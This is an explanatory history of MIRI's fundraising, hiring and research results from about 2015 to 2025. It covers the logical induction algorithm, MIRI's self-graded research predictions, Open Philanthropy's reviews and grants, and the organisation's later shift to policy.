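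In 2018, money helped MIRI find people, but slowly and at considerable expense. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports spending of just over $3.75 million, almost $1 million above the forecast from the previous December. Much of the extra money went on recruitment and a new office. MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists and hosted nine research interns, at wages good enough to attract engineers who had other offers. It added three research staff. One workshop participant joined full-time that year, and MIRI thought that about ten others had good prospects of doing so within a year.

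Funding seems to have affected the pace of hiring in 2016, mainly because MIRI was reluctant to commit to salaries it might not be able to sustain. The shortage of suitable people lasted longer and probably mattered more. In June 2015 Soares had instead expected the talent shortage to ease first and money to then become the constraint.

MIRI's standards were part of the reason. For its agent foundations work it wanted pure researchers who could work very independently, and it used to require an extremely close match in research taste (the sense of which problems and approaches are promising). Few people met that description. A larger budget could pay for the workshops, internships and trials MIRI used to find them, but it could not quickly increase their number.

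### The plan of December 2017

At the end of 2017 MIRI shifted its hiring towards software engineers. It wanted to add about ten research staff over the next two years, most of them engineers. It was starting research that involved more programming and experiments, and it thought good engineers could contribute without being independent theorists. The first two, Liptrap and Tarleton, fitted this description. Liptrap had a mathematics PhD and had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, its database of facts. Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, a search startup, and had attended MIRI's first summer fellows programme.

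The plan replaced MIRI's 2016 intention to grow to between 13 and 17 technical researchers, with a budget of $3–4 million, and then probably stop. MIRI now did not expect to run out of important work for skilled people, and it thought the extra money it could use was roughly proportional to the number of researchers it could add. It forecast spending of $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It also raised its target reserve from twelve months to eighteen because it had grown.

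The three fundraising targets were much closer together than those of 2015. With $625,000, MIRI could follow its hiring plan in 2018 but would probably have to slow or stop hiring in 2019. With $850,000 it could complete the two-year plan, and with $1.25 million it could hire about twice as fast or pay higher salaries. MIRI based these targets on its reserves and the income it expected between fundraisers, so they are a better guide to what it could sustain than the single sums of 2015.

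MIRI's advice to donors also changed. In "Why Now Matters", Soares had urged them to give without delay. In December 2017, MIRI suggested that this might be a better year than usual for its long-time supporters to consider other projects, because its reserves were much stronger. It added that it did not know of a better use for the next dollar, and that the drive's result would still affect its growth.

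Hiring started slowly. By November 2018 MIRI had added two research staff and still thought ten was possible, though ambitious (MIRI 2018). By December 2019 it had added eight, with the ninth due to start in February, which was close to the goal of about ten. The hiring cost far more than MIRI had forecast. It spent around $6 million in 2019, compared with the $3.5 million it had expected two years earlier.

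## Research results and outside reviews

MIRI raised most of its money for research. Each year Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in the main areas of its research agenda, and he and Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, later graded the results. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives three years of scores, on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The table shows the prediction first and the reported result second.

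| Area | The problem | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Giving probabilities to unproved mathematical claims; learning about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | Working out what would follow from each possible choice, and choosing well | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | Trusting successors smarter than oneself | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
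| Error tolerance | Building systems that let people correct them | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | Getting human values into a machine | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the fifteen predictions were exactly right. The least accurate predictions were about Vingean reflection, which MIRI had planned to set aside in 2016 because it had seen no major advance there since late 2012. Progress on error tolerance was disappointing in both 2015 and 2016. MIRI thought the problem might be harder than it had supposed, or might first require a better theory of logical uncertainty.

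Because MIRI graded itself, the scores are better evidence of what surprised it than of how good the research was. Each score reflects only the year's biggest result, so MIRI would give ten modest results the same mark as one. The scores also cover work MIRI had not yet written up, which outsiders could not check.

MIRI later merged the last three areas into a single category, "robust delegation". In that version the 2016 forecast looks good, with a 3 predicted and a 4 reported, because the errors went in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out. MIRI pointed this out itself. (MIRI's review of 2017 also gives the 2016 prediction for logical uncertainty as 3. Its other pages all give 5, so the 3 is probably a slip.)

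### Logical induction

The top mark for 2016 rests mainly on the algorithm described in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The algorithm gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and improves those probabilities the longer it runs.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that fact, and under the rules of probability a reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner is therefore never unsure about a digit of π, but a real reasoner who has not had time to calculate the digit has to be.

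The paper treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices. A price of 75 cents on day *n* means the reasoner then gives the sentence a 75% chance of being true. Each day, a slow theorem prover may add to the list of proved sentences.

The reasoner trades against strategies that turn the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. The strategies must be efficient, meaning that a computer can work out the orders for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. They must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price cannot switch a trader from buying to selling.

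The value of a trader's shares is uncertain while many sentences are undecided, so the paper values them under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations, over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof arrives, and then gains 50 cents a day. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

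Now take the digits of π that nobody has calculated yet. Suppose that on day *n* the market prices the claim that the *n*th digit is a 7, and that no efficient strategy can tell the late digits from random ones. If the price keeps coming out at 20 cents, a trader can sell at that price. About one share in ten will cost it a dollar, so it makes an average profit of 10 cents a share. It can limit its risk by waiting for the prover to settle old bets before it makes new ones. If the price keeps coming out at 5 cents, a trader can profit by buying instead. The only prices that leave no such opening are those that approach 10 cents:

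P*ₙ*("the *n*th digit of π is a 7") → 0.1 as *n* → ∞

Once the prover has settled a particular digit, the price of a share in that claim moves towards $1 or zero.

The paper's main theorem is that a computer can set such prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove it by constructing an algorithm that does so. They list all the efficient traders, put a cap on how much each can lose, and combine them into one "trading firm", with less weight on traders further down the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. So each day the algorithm only has to find prices at which the firm can make almost no money, whichever way the open questions turn out.

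Continuity guarantees that these prices exist. If a sentence says its own price is below 50 cents, and a trader buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise, no price is stable. A trader whose orders change gradually with the price can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does not trade.

This way of avoiding paradox is also why MIRI made so much more progress on Vingean reflection than it expected. A system that proved "if my future self proves A, then A is true" for every A would be inconsistent. In a public question-and-answer session in October 2016, MIRI explained that a similar principle works if the future self only has to give A a high probability. A logical inductor can therefore mostly trust its later beliefs, which is a small part of what an AI would need to trust a successor.

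Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm has no practical use. It runs extremely slowly, there is no computable limit on how long it takes to become confident of a provable sentence, and nobody can direct it to think about a particular question. They compared it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s that no computer can run but that resembles many useful methods in statistics. Soares called logical induction one step on a path and said it was not in itself a tool for aligning AI systems.

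### How much of it the 2015 growth paid for

In June 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Sixteen months later he thought logical induction had made serious progress on two of them, and maybe three.

Three of the paper's five authors, Garrabrant, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, had joined the staff since the drive opened. But MIRI could already afford Taylor and Critch without the drive and had arranged its summer events beforehand, so the drive can be credited mainly with Garrabrant's hiring.

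MIRI offered Garrabrant a job as a direct result of the summer events. Garrabrant first worked as an associate, a role that became paid after the fundraiser. Around the end of 2015, MIRI's researchers split logical uncertainty into two smaller problems. One was to respect known logical relations, so that two claims that cannot both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other was to learn from frequencies, as with the digits of π. They found an algorithm for each problem, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible. In 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant thought of a way to solve both problems at once.

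Garrabrant was a mathematics student interested in the subject and might have found the answer without MIRI's money. Even so, this is the clearest case of the plan working as MIRI had described it to donors. The first target, $250,000, was meant to let MIRI hire the best people from its summer events, and it would have covered this hire. The result therefore provides little evidence about the value of donations beyond that level.

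### Fewer papers and more secrecy

Soares had hoped for more and better publications from 2016 onwards. That year MIRI counted two papers at UAI, a leading AI conference. The first, written with Jan Leike, solved an old problem in game theory about how players can learn to predict one another when each is also modelling the rest. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the second, about AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Armstrong was also a MIRI research associate, but MIRI's own share in the paper was small.

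In 2017 MIRI presented papers at two more specialised meetings, TARK and FEW, and at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short account of logical induction, also came out that year. This was a modest improvement. Soares said MIRI's papers rarely suited the usual journals and conferences because MIRI deliberately chose problems that academia was unlikely to work on and approached them from unusual angles.

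Asked in October 2016 about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, Soares said it had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. He thought "Logical Induction" and the machine learning agenda were both important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less, and faster. MIRI planned to cut back on paper-writing in 2017.

In its 2017 strategy, MIRI announced that it would keep its new exploratory research private until at least late that year. It feared that some results might help others build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time for safety work. It also wanted to spare its researchers from weighing that danger for every new result. By 2020, most of its research was private by default.

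The fear was reasonable on MIRI's own assumptions, but secrecy made its research much harder to judge. Most of the measures of success Soares listed in June 2015, such as papers, venues and forum posts, only count work that people can read. His list left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon. From 2017, donors who wanted to know how the main new projects were going had to rely on MIRI's own account.

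### Open Philanthropy's two verdicts

The most thorough outside review of the research came just before this change. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months, all from the agent foundations agenda. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what one more researcher would add, which donors to the 2015 drive had also needed to know.

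Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, therefore reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole. Then everyone except the outside reviewers met for a day to compare impressions.

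The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unremarkable. The advisors thought a bright graduate student might produce as much in one to three years without a supervisor, and would do substantially better with one. The comparison is harsh, but it covers only five results, and MIRI had skewed the choice of results at Open Philanthropy's request.

The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They gave a machine-checked proof that each reasoning system in an endless chain can trust the next, provided none can put off a task forever. One reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. Fallenstein was at MIRI before the fundraiser, so the new hires contributed little to the most admired of the written papers.

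Open Philanthropy also doubted, though more tentatively, that the agenda would reduce the risk much even if it succeeded. Some of its advisors disagreed, but they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It made the smaller grant partly because it was unsure of its own judgement. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem early, and wanted to compensate its senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

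MIRI had predicted that, without far more time for discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. They were unimpressed. If MIRI was also right about the reason, donors could learn little about the research from the poor reviews. But outsiders would then have had trouble telling good research from bad, so donors had no obvious reason to believe in MIRI's work either.

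In reply, Soares said that many of the disagreements rested on mathematical intuitions that neither side could easily put into words. He could name one disagreement with Christiano, about how hard it would be to align an AI without a sound theory of how it does its abstract reasoning. He also blamed himself for explaining the agenda badly, because he had assumed that he and Open Philanthropy shared more concepts than they did.

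A year later Open Philanthropy changed its mind about funding MIRI, though its view of the research changed much less. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. More importantly, a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field had written a very positive review of logical induction. Before that, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

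Most of its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it now saw a better case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and that was enough for a funder willing to take risks. The grant therefore depended heavily on one anonymous review of one result. If the fundraiser made Garrabrant's work possible, it also helped bring in a grant about six times what the fundraiser raised.

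### The neural network question

Wei Dai had already raised the possibility that worried the advisors. In 2015, Dai asked about the plan for a second research team, and Soares asked in return which approaches Dai thought most promising. Dai replied in a comment under MIRI's post that it looked like "pretty clear sailing" for neural networks to become the first form of general AI. Several teams with new grants were working on making such networks safer, but Dai saw nobody taking the longer view and suggested a team for it. Part of its work would be to learn how to teach such an AI to do philosophy. Soares did not reply in the thread.

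In MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, Taylor et al. looked for methods with strong guarantees, because in some systems a single small mistake can be disastrous. The agenda's topics included how a system such as a cooking robot can notice when it is unsure, how to train systems to imitate people at difficult tasks, and how to supervise a system whose actions are hard to evaluate. Taylor, who led the work, explained in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* that the project was about highly capable systems that resemble present-day machine learning.

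Taylor gave several reasons for starting it. If powerful AI came soon, the world would have done less safety research by then, so work aimed at that possibility was more neglected. Machine learning systems were also concrete enough to think about clearly, and good early papers might give other researchers something to build on. Soares attributed it to new researchers bringing their own views rather than to a change of strategy, which makes it another result of the 2015 hiring.

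The results were thin. MIRI counted most of this work under error tolerance and value specification. Progress in both areas fell short in 2016, although MIRI had planned to give them more attention. MIRI explained that the investigations were still at an early stage and that writing had taken up research time. During 2017 MIRI reduced its focus on the agenda, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and the people working on it left. The programme lasted little more than a year and had only a handful of staff, so it was a poor test of whether the problems were soluble.

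MIRI did keep working on one problem close to Dai's. In 2017 it took up what it called subsystem alignment, the problem of how to keep an AI from developing internal processes that pursue their own goals.

### After 2017

The private research that MIRI began in 2017 went against Dai's advice. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had approached it badly, but progress was too slow for the time he thought was left. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

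The older mathematical work outlasted it. In 2018 MIRI recast the agent foundations agenda as "Embedded Agency", the study of how a reasoner can think and decide well when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. The public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was Garrabrant's new framework for describing agents and Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. Garrabrant and Kosoy had both been among the first paid associates in 2015.

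In 2023 MIRI concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It turned to policy and communications, aiming to get governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its agent foundations team left in 2024. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for such a halt to a general audience. That December MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million, the same amount that in 2015 was supposed to pay for a second research team.
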